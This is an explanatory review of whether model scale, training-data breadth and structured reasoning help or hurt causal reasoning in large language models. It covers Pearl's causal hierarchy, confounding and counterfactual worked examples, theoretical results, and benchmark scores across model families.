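# Scale, data breadth, structured reasoning and causal reasoning in large language models

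## What is being compared: causal reasoning, scale, data breadth and structure

Causal reasoning means using a model of what causes what to work out what would happen if someone took an action, or what would have happened if things had been different. A doctor reasons causally when deciding whether a drug will help a patient, and so does a judge who asks whether an injury would have occurred without the defendant's act. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions like these every day.

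Developers have improved large language models mainly by making them bigger and training them on a very wide range of text. More recently, they have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Little of this work has targeted causal reasoning, and the question is whether it trades off against causal reasoning or produces it anyway. Researchers use each of the terms "causal", "reasoning" and "trade off" in more than one sense.

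### Language models, scale and breadth

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). During training, a procedure compares those probabilities with the word that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that word more probable. After trillions of these comparisons, the network can generate text by outputting a word, adding it to the text, and running again.

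Developers then train the network further in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they use example questions paired with the answers the model should give. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they need only questions whose final answers a program can check. The model generates several solutions to each question, the program checks each final answer, and training makes solutions like the correct ones more probable.

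Scale means the number of parameters and the computing power used in training. Models range from a few billion parameters to many hundreds of billions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays an estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025. Computing power per answer is a separate quantity, since a small model that writes for a long time can use more of it than a large model that answers at once.

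Data breadth is the range of text a model is trained on, not the amount. Doubling a collection of news articles by adding more news articles would hardly change its breadth. In commercial models, though, parameter count, computing power, amount of text and breadth have tended to rise together, so it is hard to attribute an improvement to any one of them.

### What counts as structured reasoning

People use "structured reasoning" for at least three kinds of addition to a language model. The most common is the chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to do this at length. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning, which write out a derivation and then a probability, with main supervised models that output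 the probability directly.

Another approach changes the network, for example by altering which other words it can use when processing each word. A third leaves the network unchanged and pairs it with something external, such as an explicit diagram of causes, a programming environment or a statistics package. If a package does the calculation, a correct answer is evidence about the package as much as about the model. The model still has to choose the right diagram and the right question to ask of it, which may well be harder than the calculation.

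The word "causal" often causes confusion because, in "causal attention" and "causal language model", it means that the model processes text from left to right, and doesn't imply any ability to reason about causes. Attention is the component that lets each word in a text draw on other words, and in causal attention each word can draw only on itself and the words before it. A causal language model is a decoder-only model, which works this way, whereas an encoder lets every word draw on the whole input at once. Engineers borrowed the adjective from signal processing, where a causal filter is one whose output does not depend on future input.

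### Three levels of causal question

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, with everyday examples: association, intervention and counterfactuals. At the level of association, a shop might ask whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which it can answer from its sales records. At the level of intervention, it might ask what will happen if it doubles the price. Old records alone can't answer that, even if the price was once that high, because customers may have had other reasons for buying or not buying at the time. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently.

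Answering questions above the level of association requires some account of how the data came about. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. A structural causal model adds a rule that sets each variable's value from its causes and a random term. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four parts: the hidden background variables, the variables inside the model, the rules, and a probability distribution over the hidden variables. The action do(X = x) is then defined as replacing the rule for X with the constant x and leaving every other rule unchanged.

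Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to illustrate how observing a variable's value differs from setting it. If someone sees that the dice sum to 2, both must show a one, so the difference between them is certainly zero. But suppose the person recording the game writes down 2 for the sum, whatever the dice show. The probability that the difference is zero is then still 1/6, because writing down a number doesn't affect the dice.

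### A treatment that looks harmful and helps

The same distinction matters much more in medicine. Suppose half of all patients with an illness have a severe form (Z = 1) and half have a mild form (Z = 0). Doctors give a treatment (X = 1) to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Among mild patients, 90% recover (Y = 1) with the treatment and 80% without it. Among severe patients, 40% recover with it and 30% without it. For 1,000 patients, the numbers are as follows.

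| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both severe and milder cases. The bottom row alone can make the treatment look harmful, because it shows recovery of 0.50 among the treated and 0.70 among the untreated. That difference arises because four in five treated patients were severe cases to begin with, against one in five of the untreated.

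Severity is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate whether or not one affects the other. The causal graph has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. To find the effect of treating everybody, one deletes the arrow from severity to treatment, because severity would no longer affect who gets treated.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the resulting formula from two things that this deletion leaves alone. The share of severe patients stays at one half, because treatment comes after severity. And the chance of recovery for a patient of known severity and known treatment stays the same, because the illness responds to the drug in the same way whoever decided to give it. That yields the backdoor adjustment formula:

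P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

In words: take the recovery rate at each level of severity, then average the rates using the severity mix of the whole population.

- Treat everyone, do(X = 1): 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65
- Treat no one, do(X = 0): 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

So the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10, although the raw comparison suggested that it lowers it by 0.20. In this example, observing and acting differ only in the weights given to the two recovery rates for the treated, 0.9 and 0.4. The raw figure uses weights of 0.2 and 0.8, while the figure for acting uses 0.5 and 0.5.

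Adjusting for another measured variable is sometimes wrong. Suppose the 1,000 records stay the same, but Z is high blood pressure measured after the treatment, and the treatment raises it. The arrow between X and Z then points the other way. Nothing confounds treatment and recovery any more, so the bottom row gives the correct answer, and the treatment does cut recovery from 0.70 to 0.50. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use a similar blood pressure example to motivate their general rule, the backdoor criterion. Under this rule, a set of variables is safe to adjust for if none of them is an effect of X and together they block every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Someone has to know which way the arrows point before using the rule, and the table does not show this. How far this limits a system that learns only from observation is a theoretical question.

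The numbers above are invented, but the problem is common enough in medicine to have a name, confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, uses the term for cases where the reason a doctor prescribed a treatment, such as how ill the patient was, also affects the patient's outcome. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated studies of critically ill patients to find out how easily this confounding would lead researchers to wrongly conclude that a treatment was useless or harmful. Reversals also occur outside treatment decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China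 within every age group.

Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. In an invented case from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones, but only 25% would survive if everyone got the drug and 40% if no one did. The doctors mostly gave the drug to people with a natural resistance to the disease, whom it helped.

### Counterfactuals in three steps

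One patient in the table had a severe case, was not treated and did not recover. The probability that this patient would have recovered with treatment may differ from 0.4, the recovery rate for treated severe patients, because the failure to recover may be a sign of hidden factors, such as general frailty, that would also have mattered under treatment.

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, sets out a procedure of three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

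1. Infer the hidden terms from what actually happened.
2. Change the action, by replacing the rule for X with the constant.
3. Recompute the outcome with the changed rule and the inferred hidden terms.

Carrying this out requires the rule that determines whether each patient recovers, and recovery rates alone do not determine that rule. Suppose each patient has a single hidden frailty score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and recovers if the score is no higher than the recovery rate for their severity and treatment. An untreated severe patient who did not recover must have a score above 0.3. With treatment, the threshold would have been 0.4, so the patient would have recovered only if their score was between 0.3 and 0.4. The probability of that is 0.1/0.7, or 1/7.

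If chance instead makes a fresh, independent draw for each combination of severity and treatment, the patient's bad luck without treatment doesn't help predict their luck with it, and the answer is 0.4. Both rules reproduce every number in the table and give the same values for the two policies, 0.65 and 0.55. Other rules that also fit give answers anywhere from 1/7 to 4/7. A randomized trial of any size would not narrow this range, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

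*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) describes a game in which a player wins a dollar by correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin. Either guess wins half the time, so in an experiment the choice of guess has no effect on average winnings. But a player who has just won can be certain that the other guess would have lost.

Tests of language models differ in which rule they use. Lu and colleagues generate their questions with independent draws, the rule that gives 0.4 for the severe patient. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) uses a single hidden score and a threshold, the rule that gives 1/7. A counterfactual question has one right answer only under a specified rule, so a fair test has to state the rule or ask only for quantities that do not depend on it.

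### Knowing causes and reasoning about them

Causal knowledge consists of stored facts about causes, such as that smoking causes cancer, which can be recalled without reasoning. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text in which people state causes outright, so they can be expected to hold a lot of this knowledge.

Most natural test questions mix recall and inference. A model asked whether the treatment in the table helps might answer yes because treatments in medical writing usually help, and so get the sign of the effect right without using the numbers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a 2026 comparison of people and language models, uses everyday scenes that unavoidably mix the two. For example, judging what follows from spilling a glass of water on a table requires knowing that water makes tables wet. Such scenes are suitable for studying everyday reasoning, but a correct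 answer doesn't show whether it came from recall or inference.

Chen and colleagues separate causal reasoning from recall by changing the variable names in their questions. Some questions use real names with sensible causal links. Others use real names but link them at random, so traffic congestion may affect rainfall and stored facts don't help. The rest use meaningless four-letter strings as names. If a model does well on the first kind and badly on the others, recall probably accounts for much of its success.

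Lu and colleagues go further and put the entire structural causal model into the question, with every arrow and probability, so that only the derivation and the arithmetic remain. They point out that this makes intervention questions easier than association questions. In the severity example, one can compute recovery under do(X = 1) using the population's severity mix of 0.5 and 0.5, but to compute recovery among patients who happened to get the treatment, one first has to work out that 80% of them are severe cases. Higher scores on intervention questions in such a test therefore don't show that a model mastered Pearl's second level before the first.

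Knowledge still matters for causal reasoning outside the laboratory. Drawing the arrow from severity to treatment, for example, requires knowing something about how doctors choose treatments. But a claim that a model reasons about causes needs evidence that recall alone cannot explain.

### Three meanings of "trade off"

The claim that scale or breadth trades off against causal reasoning may mean any of three things. One can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

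The decline claim is that causal ability falls as models get larger or their training data gets broader. To support it, researchers would have to show that larger or more broadly trained models score lower on the same causal questions, with everything else equal. A causal score that rises from 40% to 50% while a mathematics score rises from 40% to 90% is a disappointing improvement rather than a decline.

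Holding everything else equal is hard. A newer model is typically larger, was trained on different text and has had more post-training, so a comparison across companies has the same problem as the severe patients, with release date as one possible confounder. Lu and colleagues reduce the problem by staying within one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. An equivalent test of breadth would train several models of one size on equal amounts of text, with a broader range of text for some than for others. This is expensive at commercial sizes and much more feasible with small networks.

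The budget claim is that spending a fixed budget on dedicated causal training improves causal ability more than spending it on a larger model. This can hold even if causal ability rises steadily with size. Testing the claim requires comparing the full costs of both approaches and scoring them on the same questions. Chen and colleagues come close to this when they train a 14-billion-parameter model on causal problems and compare it with other models, one of which has 671 billion parameters. But the other models had no such training, and the 671-billion-parameter model wrote the worked solutions used in the smaller model's supervised training, so the smaller model's full cost includes part of the larger model's cost.

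The side-effect claim is that dedicated causal training reduces a model's general ability. The comparison is between the same model before and after that training, on tasks unrelated to causation. Chen and colleagues include three outside mathematics tests, which provide some evidence. But mathematics is similar to the calculations they train on, and a model could stay good at it while getting worse at translation or conversation, which these tests would not detect.

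## What theory says a model can learn about causes from text

In the severity example, a reader had to know which way the arrows pointed before choosing a formula, and the table did not show this. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are the norm. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, data from one of Pearl's three levels are almost never enough to answer every question at the next level up. If language models learned only from records of what happened to whom, the theorem would limit them at any size. But text also contains other information, and most of the theoretical disagreement is about how much it helps.

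### Two models with identical records

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment, recovery and two hidden fair coins per patient, which make four equally common kinds of patient. In model A, the first coin determines treatment and the second determines recovery, so the treatment has no effect. In model B, patients get the treatment if their two coins match. Patients whose first coin is heads recover with or without treatment, and those with tails then heads recover only if someone treats them.

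| Hidden coins | Model A, as observed | Model B, as observed | Model B, everyone treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, tails | Untreated, no recovery | Treated, no recovery | No recovery |
| Tails, heads | Untreated, recovery | Untreated, no recovery | Recovery |
| Heads, tails | Treated, no recovery | Untreated, recovery | Recovery |
| Heads, heads | Treated, recovery | Treated, recovery | Recovery |

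Both "as observed" columns contain each combination of treatment and recovery once, so each combination has an observed frequency of 1/4 in both models. If everyone gets the treatment, recovery stays at 1/2 in model A but rises to 3/4 in model B, because the drug in model B helps only one kind of patient and those patients are never treated in the observed data.

A quarter of all patients were treated and recovered. Half were untreated, and no record shows how they would have done with the treatment. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/4 if none of them would have recovered with it, and 3/4 if all of them would have. The bottom row of the severity table gives the same range, because 250 of the 1,000 patients were treated and recovered and 500 were untreated. The true value there was 0.65. A billion more records would give more precise estimates of the two ends of the range but would not narrow it.

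For a given structural causal model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every other model that gives the same lower-level answers also gives the same higher-level answers. The general theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, is that the models with any collapse have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Intervention never collapses to association, because there is always another model with the same frequencies and different effects. Counterfactuals collapse to intervention in a few models. If Y simply copies X, for example, experiments also determine the counterfactuals.

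Bareinboim and colleagues add that extra computing time and memory don't help. A larger network trained on the records of model A or model B can at best learn the same four quarters. This counts against the expectation that scale alone will solve the problem, but it doesn't support the decline claim, because nothing in the proof implies that a larger network does worse than a small one.

The theorem rules out causal inference from lower-level data only when no assumptions are made, and Bareinboim and colleagues spend much of their chapter on what becomes possible with some. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar result by another route in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions works only in a "meager" set of models, a topologist's term for a negligibly small one. But one added fact can make such inference possible.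 Anyone who learns that doctors assigned the treatment by tossing a coin unrelated to the patient's health can discard model B and read the effect off the records.

### Why text is a different kind of data

A single sentence can state that fact about the coin toss, and medical journals contain many such sentences. The theorem concerns samples of the variables themselves, such as who took the drug and who recovered. Text also contains reports of randomized trials, statements that one thing causes another, and textbook explanations of backdoor adjustment. A language model only observes text, but that text contains information about interventions on patients.

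Pearl had long argued that machine learning was stuck at the level of association, but he came to accept that training text might itself contain causal information. When Dana Mackenzie (2023), his co-author on *The Book of Why*, asked him about ChatGPT and GPT-4, he answered, "I have had to reconsider my proof". He had not taken this possibility into account.

*At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the concession and argues that a powerful enough learner can learn causality if its data contain abstract descriptions of causes, or records of what people knew, what they decided, what they did and what happened next. The backdoor criterion explains when such records are enough. If a doctor's notes record everything that influenced the choice of treatment, they record the confounders, and adjusting for them gives the right effect. If the doctor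 also considered how frail the patient looked but didn't write that down, the notes lack a confounder, like the severity table without its severity column. A reader's comment under the post adds that a model is also limited by which situations its data cover. A model trained on health records might predict the effects of smoking on Earth, but it would have little information about smoking aboard the International Space Station.

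Pearl was still not optimistic about scale after his concession. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), the podcaster Sam Harris lists "why LLMs won't spawn AGI" among the topics of his conversation with Pearl. That claim is much broader than one about causal questions, and someone could hold it while agreeing that models can learn about causes from books. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue that more data, memory and computation will not solve every decision problem, and trace the fragility of current systems to the lack of an explicit language for causal mechanisms. They describe this as the current state of affairs, not a fundamental barrier.

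### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, also noticed the loophole and drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. In their example, a researcher can infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, or can read it on Wikipedia. Language models do the second, and Zečević and colleagues regard only the first as understanding.

They formalize this idea as a meta structural causal model, whose observed data contain the answers to questions about interventions in another model. Suppose half of all countries are wealthy. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is wealthy and a coin lands heads, and it has many Nobel laureates if it is wealthy and a separate coin lands heads. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of the chocolate-eating ones do. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave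 the overall share at a quarter. The meta model for this example has a single variable whose value is the causal graph, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates. Anyone who observes that value can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, and can conclude without an experiment that the share would stay at a quarter. Similarly, a reader can learn from an encyclopedia how altitude and temperature are causally related.

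According to the "correlation of causal facts" conjecture, a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training text and was the answer that minimized training error for that question. This would also explain its mistakes, since text contains false statements about causes.

Zečević and colleagues argue that a proof would require identifying the meta model behind the training text, showing that causal facts are the answers with the lowest training error, and showing that language models give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and test only the third. The results were mixed enough that they call the models weak parrots. For instance, when they asked GPT-3 about the links in a known causal graph, rewording the question could change the graph it produced.

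One of the paper's own tests counts against the strict version of the conjecture. It gave models short causal chains built from invented nouns such as "quab" and "wahrg" and asked whether the first thing caused the last. GPT-3 answered none of the six questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered all six. Because the nouns were invented, no article can have stated the answers. A defender could reply that GPT-4 recited a general rule found in its training text (if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z). But a student using the backdoor formula also applies a stored rule to unfamiliar variables. If that counts as recitation, a model that only recites can still reason about causes; otherwise, the conjecture is false for these six questions, which are admittedly very easy.

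The appeal to training error has a similar weakness, because low training error doesn't show whether a network calculates answers or has memorized them. When a textbook prints a problem followed by its answer, either kind of network can predict the answer well. But if the training text contains many variations of a problem and each appears only once, calculating may well be an easier way to reduce the error than memorizing.

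Zečević and colleagues also see it as a weakness that language models learn from text rather than from physical measurements. But measurements of altitude and temperature are purely observational, so by the hierarchy theorem they can reveal which one causes the other only with added assumptions, such as the linear relationship and non-Gaussian noise in the method that Zečević and colleagues mention. A physics textbook that describes an experiment contains more causal information than those measurements.

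The parrots argument holds for some questions. If a model says that smoking causes cancer, recall fully explains the answer. If a new drug has only patchy observational records and no trials, the text may not contain enough evidence to determine what the drug does. A fluent answer would then be a guess or a repetition of somebody else's guess. A human epidemiologist with the same records could do no better, so this is a limit of the evidence and not a special defect of language models. Some questions between these two cases, like those of Lu and colleagues, state the causal graph and the probabilities and ask for a calculation. Neither the hierarchy theorem nor the parrots argument rules out a model learning to answer them.

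### What an adaptable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that performs well when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model. The result holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

The basic step of the proof applies to models A and B. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient will recover, and scores one point for a correct bet and zero otherwise. Before each bet, someone announces a change to the environment: with probability q everyone gets the treatment, and with probability 1 − q something prevents all recovery. If p is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the chance of recovery is qp. The best bet switches from "no recovery" to "recovery" when qp passes 1/2, which happens at q = 1/(2p).

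- In model A, p = 1/2, and betting on recovery is never better, even at q = 1.
- In model B, p = 3/4, and the switch comes at q = 2/3.

An observer can therefore tell the two models apart from the bets alone, which is impossible from the records. Richens and Everitt's algorithm makes many queries like this, mixing different changes to find the points where the best decision flips. It uses those points to recover every arrow and probability among the variables that affect the agent's score, including variables the agent never sees.

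Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows for some regret, meaning the average score an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Suppose the betting agent in model B may lose up to 0.1 points. It loses |2qp − 1| points on a wrong bet, so it can switch bets anywhere between q = 0.60 and q = 0.73, and the observer's estimate of p lies between 0.68 and 0.83. In general, when regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the algorithm may miss the weakest arrows. Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables and one arrow between them. Even when they allowed regret of 30% of the difference in expected score between the two decisions, the algorithm got the direction of the arrow right in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

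A third theorem gives the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Together, the theorems show that adapting to these changes is equivalent to having learned the causal model.

None of this contradicts the hierarchy theorem. Richens and Everitt place no restriction on what data the agent learned from, and they state that an agent can't learn a causal model, or adapt, if its training data don't determine that model. Their example is a classifier that has seen only the joint frequencies of labels and features. It can't adapt to every change, because those frequencies don't show whether the labels cause the features or the reverse. Data from a changed environment can help settle the direction. If a disease causes a symptom, a known change in how common the disease is will change how common the symptom is, but it won't if the symptom causes the disease.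 Records from a second hospital, with a note of what differs there, could therefore reveal the direction, while more records from the first hospital wouldn't.

The best theoretical argument that data breadth helps causal learning is that text from many countries, periods and professions describes many different environments. A model that predicts all of it well is under some pressure to learn what stays fixed when other things change. Richens and Everitt speculate that causal models learned this way could explain some of the unexpected general abilities of AI systems.

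However, their theorems do not establish this for language models. Some of the assumptions hold for training on text. The proofs require that the agent's decisions don't change the environment, and predicting the next word of an existing document doesn't change the document. (This assumption fails once a chatbot gives advice that people follow. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation".) The proofs also require that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, which is true of predicting words. They exclude a vanishingly small set of finely balanced environments.

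Text training doesn't meet the important requirement, which is that the agent have low regret under every change of a certain type to every relevant variable, including mixtures of such changes. Training rewards a low average error on documents that people happened to write. A model can do well on that average while being badly wrong about rare or unprecedented situations, where causal knowledge matters most. The texts also rarely come with a label for what changed. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal a less complete causal model, and nobody has shown how complete a model ordinary text prediction requires.

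An agent could meet all the assumptions without reasoning about causes explicitly. Richens and Everitt prove that such an agent's policy holds the same information as a causal model, because an observer can reconstruct one from the other. For example, an enormous lookup table with the right bet for every announced change would satisfy the theorem.

### Transformers trained to predict time series

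A more direct result concerns the type of network behind current language models, the decoder-only transformer. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, consider a set of quantities measured repeatedly over time, each of which depends on some earlier values of itself and the others. They prove that under certain conditions a perfect forecaster reveals the causal graph. An arrow runs from variable j, ℓ steps earlier, to variable i if and only if

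E[(∂ log p(X_i,t | past) / ∂ x_j,t−ℓ)²] > 0

A past variable is a direct cause of variable i if, and only if, changing its value while holding the rest of the past fixed can change the forecast for i. This can work without experiments because the conditions supply the causal assumptions that the hierarchy theorem requires. Time order determines the direction of every arrow, and with no hidden confounders, any dependence that remains after accounting for the rest of the past must be causal.

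In practice, Wang and colleagues train a transformer to forecast, estimate how much each past value contributes to each forecast, and keep the largest contributions as arrows in a causal graph. They don't base the graph on attention weights, because deep networks mix information between positions and a large weight needn't mean a large effect. On simulated series, the method matched or beat established algorithms for finding causal graphs, and its accuracy improved with more data and more varied data. The title overstates the transformer's role, though. Wang and colleagues note that any model that fits the forecast distribution will do, and they chose the transformer because it scales well.

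A hidden confounder can make the method infer a false cause. For example, a barometer's reading falls before a storm because air pressure drives both. If the data include the reading and the storm but not the pressure, changing the past reading changes the model's forecast of the storm, so the method draws an arrow from the barometer to the storm. Wang and colleagues list hidden variables and effects within a single time step as limitations, and propose handling them afterwards with other algorithms. The difficulties are much greater with ordinary text.

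| Condition in the proof | Ordinary text |
|---|---|
| No hidden variable creates a false dependence | The writer's knowledge and purpose, and the events described, shape many words at once and lie outside the text |
| Causes come at earlier time steps than effects | Word order need not follow event order: "the patient died because the dose was too high" |
| The input window covers all direct causes | A document may depend on conversations and events from years before |
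| No causal effects cancel exactly | Probably true in most cases |
| Smooth relationships, so that the derivatives exist | Words are discrete, and a word has no slightly larger value |

The variables in text are also different, since they are words, so the method would at best find which earlier words influence which later ones. For the sentence about the dose, its graph would have an arrow from "died" to "dose", even though among the patients the dose influences death.

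## Causal reasoning scores across model sizes and families

Theory doesn't settle whether larger networks do better on causal questions, so researchers have given the same causal tests to many models and compared the scores. Within a family of models, where training methods are at least similar, scores mostly rise with size, contrary to the claim that they decline. The gains tend to shrink among the larger models. Much of the remaining variation is related to training data and to how much a model reasons before answering.

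*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared 28 models, from OpenAI's ada, with 350 million parameters, to GPT-4. Its benchmark, CaLM, has 126,334 questions covering 46 causal tasks in English and Chinese. Size consistently predicted accuracy among models from the same maker but not across makers, a finding that is still useful although the models are long out of date. Release date may explain part of the pattern within a maker, since each new generation of OpenAI's models also did better than the last.

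Chen, Peng and colleagues also found that, for 19 of the 21 kinds of causal question they tested, models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. Supervised fine-tuning on material unrelated to causality made little difference. Every model's accuracy fell almost to zero on the most complex questions.

### Whether one statement explains another

*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tested 21 open models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its 3,008 questions come from school materials for grades 9 to 12. Each question gives an assertion and a reason, and the model has to answer whether the reason explains the assertion. One biology question pairs two true statements, neither of which explains the other: the cerebellum controls coordination, and the medulla controls coughing and sneezing.

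The hard cases are the 1,895 pairs in which both statements are true. The reason explains the assertion in 1,177 of them but not in the other 718, so a program that always answered yes would get 62% right. Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model gets only 59%, but it can distinguish the two kinds of pair to some extent, because it answers yes to 53% of the pairs in which the reason explains the assertion and only 32% of those in which it doesn't.

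For this reason Liu and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of correct yes answers, TN the correct noes, FP the wrong yeses and FN the wrong noes. Then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN)]

The coefficient is 1 for perfect answers, about 0 for answers unrelated to the truth, and −1 for answers that are always wrong. If a model always answers yes, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the coefficient is set to 0 by convention. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave 938 correct yeses, 546 correct noes, 169 wrong yeses and 237 wrong noes, which gives a coefficient of 0.55 and an accuracy of 79%.

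The table shows how often some of the models answered yes when both statements were true.

| Model | Yes to real explanations | Yes to false ones | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 100% | 62% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 13% | 40% | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 32% | 59% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 32% | 69% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 36% | 77% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 27% | 45% | 0.01 |
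| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 29% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80% | 26% | 78% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87% | 34% | 79% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 64% | 70% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% | 48% | 74% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 64% | 72% | 0.37 |

Liu and colleagues describe a drift from rejecting too many explanations in small models to accepting too many in large ones. Their main example is Llama, whose accuracy at rejecting false explanations falls from 87% at 1 billion parameters to 64% at 70 billion. This fall doesn't by itself support the decline claim, because the smallest Llama rejects nearly everything, including 88% of the real explanations. It can't distinguish real explanations from false ones, while the 70-billion-parameter model can. The drift also doesn't appear in every model family. Qwen2.5 shows it, but in the newer Qwen3 family the largest model is better than the smallest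 at both accepting real explanations and rejecting false ones, and Google's Gemma 3 models all readily answer yes.

Gemma 3's coefficient falls from 0.43 at 12 billion parameters to 0.37 at 27 billion, the only drop among the 16 steps from one size to the next in the five families. Most of the drop seems to come from the larger model's greater tendency to answer yes. Signal detection theory, a standard way to separate that tendency from the ability to tell cases apart, converts the two yes rates to a normal scale and subtracts one from the other. This gives 1.18 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 1.12 for the larger one, so the ability is nearly the same but did not improve with size.

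Liu and colleagues find that the coefficient levels off at about 0.50 to 0.58 among the best models. In Qwen2.5, going from 14 to 72 billion parameters raises it only from 0.53 to 0.55. The best models reach 0.66 when the pairs that contain a false statement are included, because larger models are good at spotting the false statement. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to tell correlation from causation does not emerge from current scaling.

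That conclusion is too strong for this test, because some of the explanations it covers aren't causal. In one mathematics item, for example, the explanation for why an angle is 110° is that two adjacent angles on a line add up to 180°. Mathematics makes up a quarter of the questions and is among the easier subjects. The largest models from four families average 0.53 in mathematics, compared with 0.32 in biology. The plateau therefore mixes several abilities, and the score for natural causes alone may well be lower than 0.55.

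Liu and colleagues suspect that models use similarity of meaning as a shortcut. When Microsoft's Phi-4-14B wrongly accepted an explanation, the two statements had an average similarity of 0.571, compared with 0.547 when it correctly rejected one. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, so similarity is somewhat related to the errors but can't explain most of the answers.

### Three levels of question about one passage

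CLEAR-3K requires a model to use its own knowledge of biology or physics, whereas *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the relevant causes in a short passage. *METER* has 4,145 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions that have five options. In its medical example, a blocked artery has deprived a patient's heart muscle of blood. The lowest-level question asks what caused the lack of blood flow, the intervention question asks what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and the counterfactual question asks whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

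To make recall less useful, Li and colleagues gave three advanced models each cause and effect without the passage, and kept only the pairs that all three classified as having no inherent causal link. The scores below are for direct questions without worked examples. Guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.5% | 31.3% | 25.9% |
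| Qwen3 4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.3% | 64.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.0% | 67.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Above 4 billion parameters, larger models are no better at finding the cause. The passages state or imply that cause, so this task is closer to reading comprehension than to Pearl's level of association. Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters adds about 18 points on each of the other two levels. This is the best evidence here against the decline claim, because it comes from one model family and size helps most on the harder questions.

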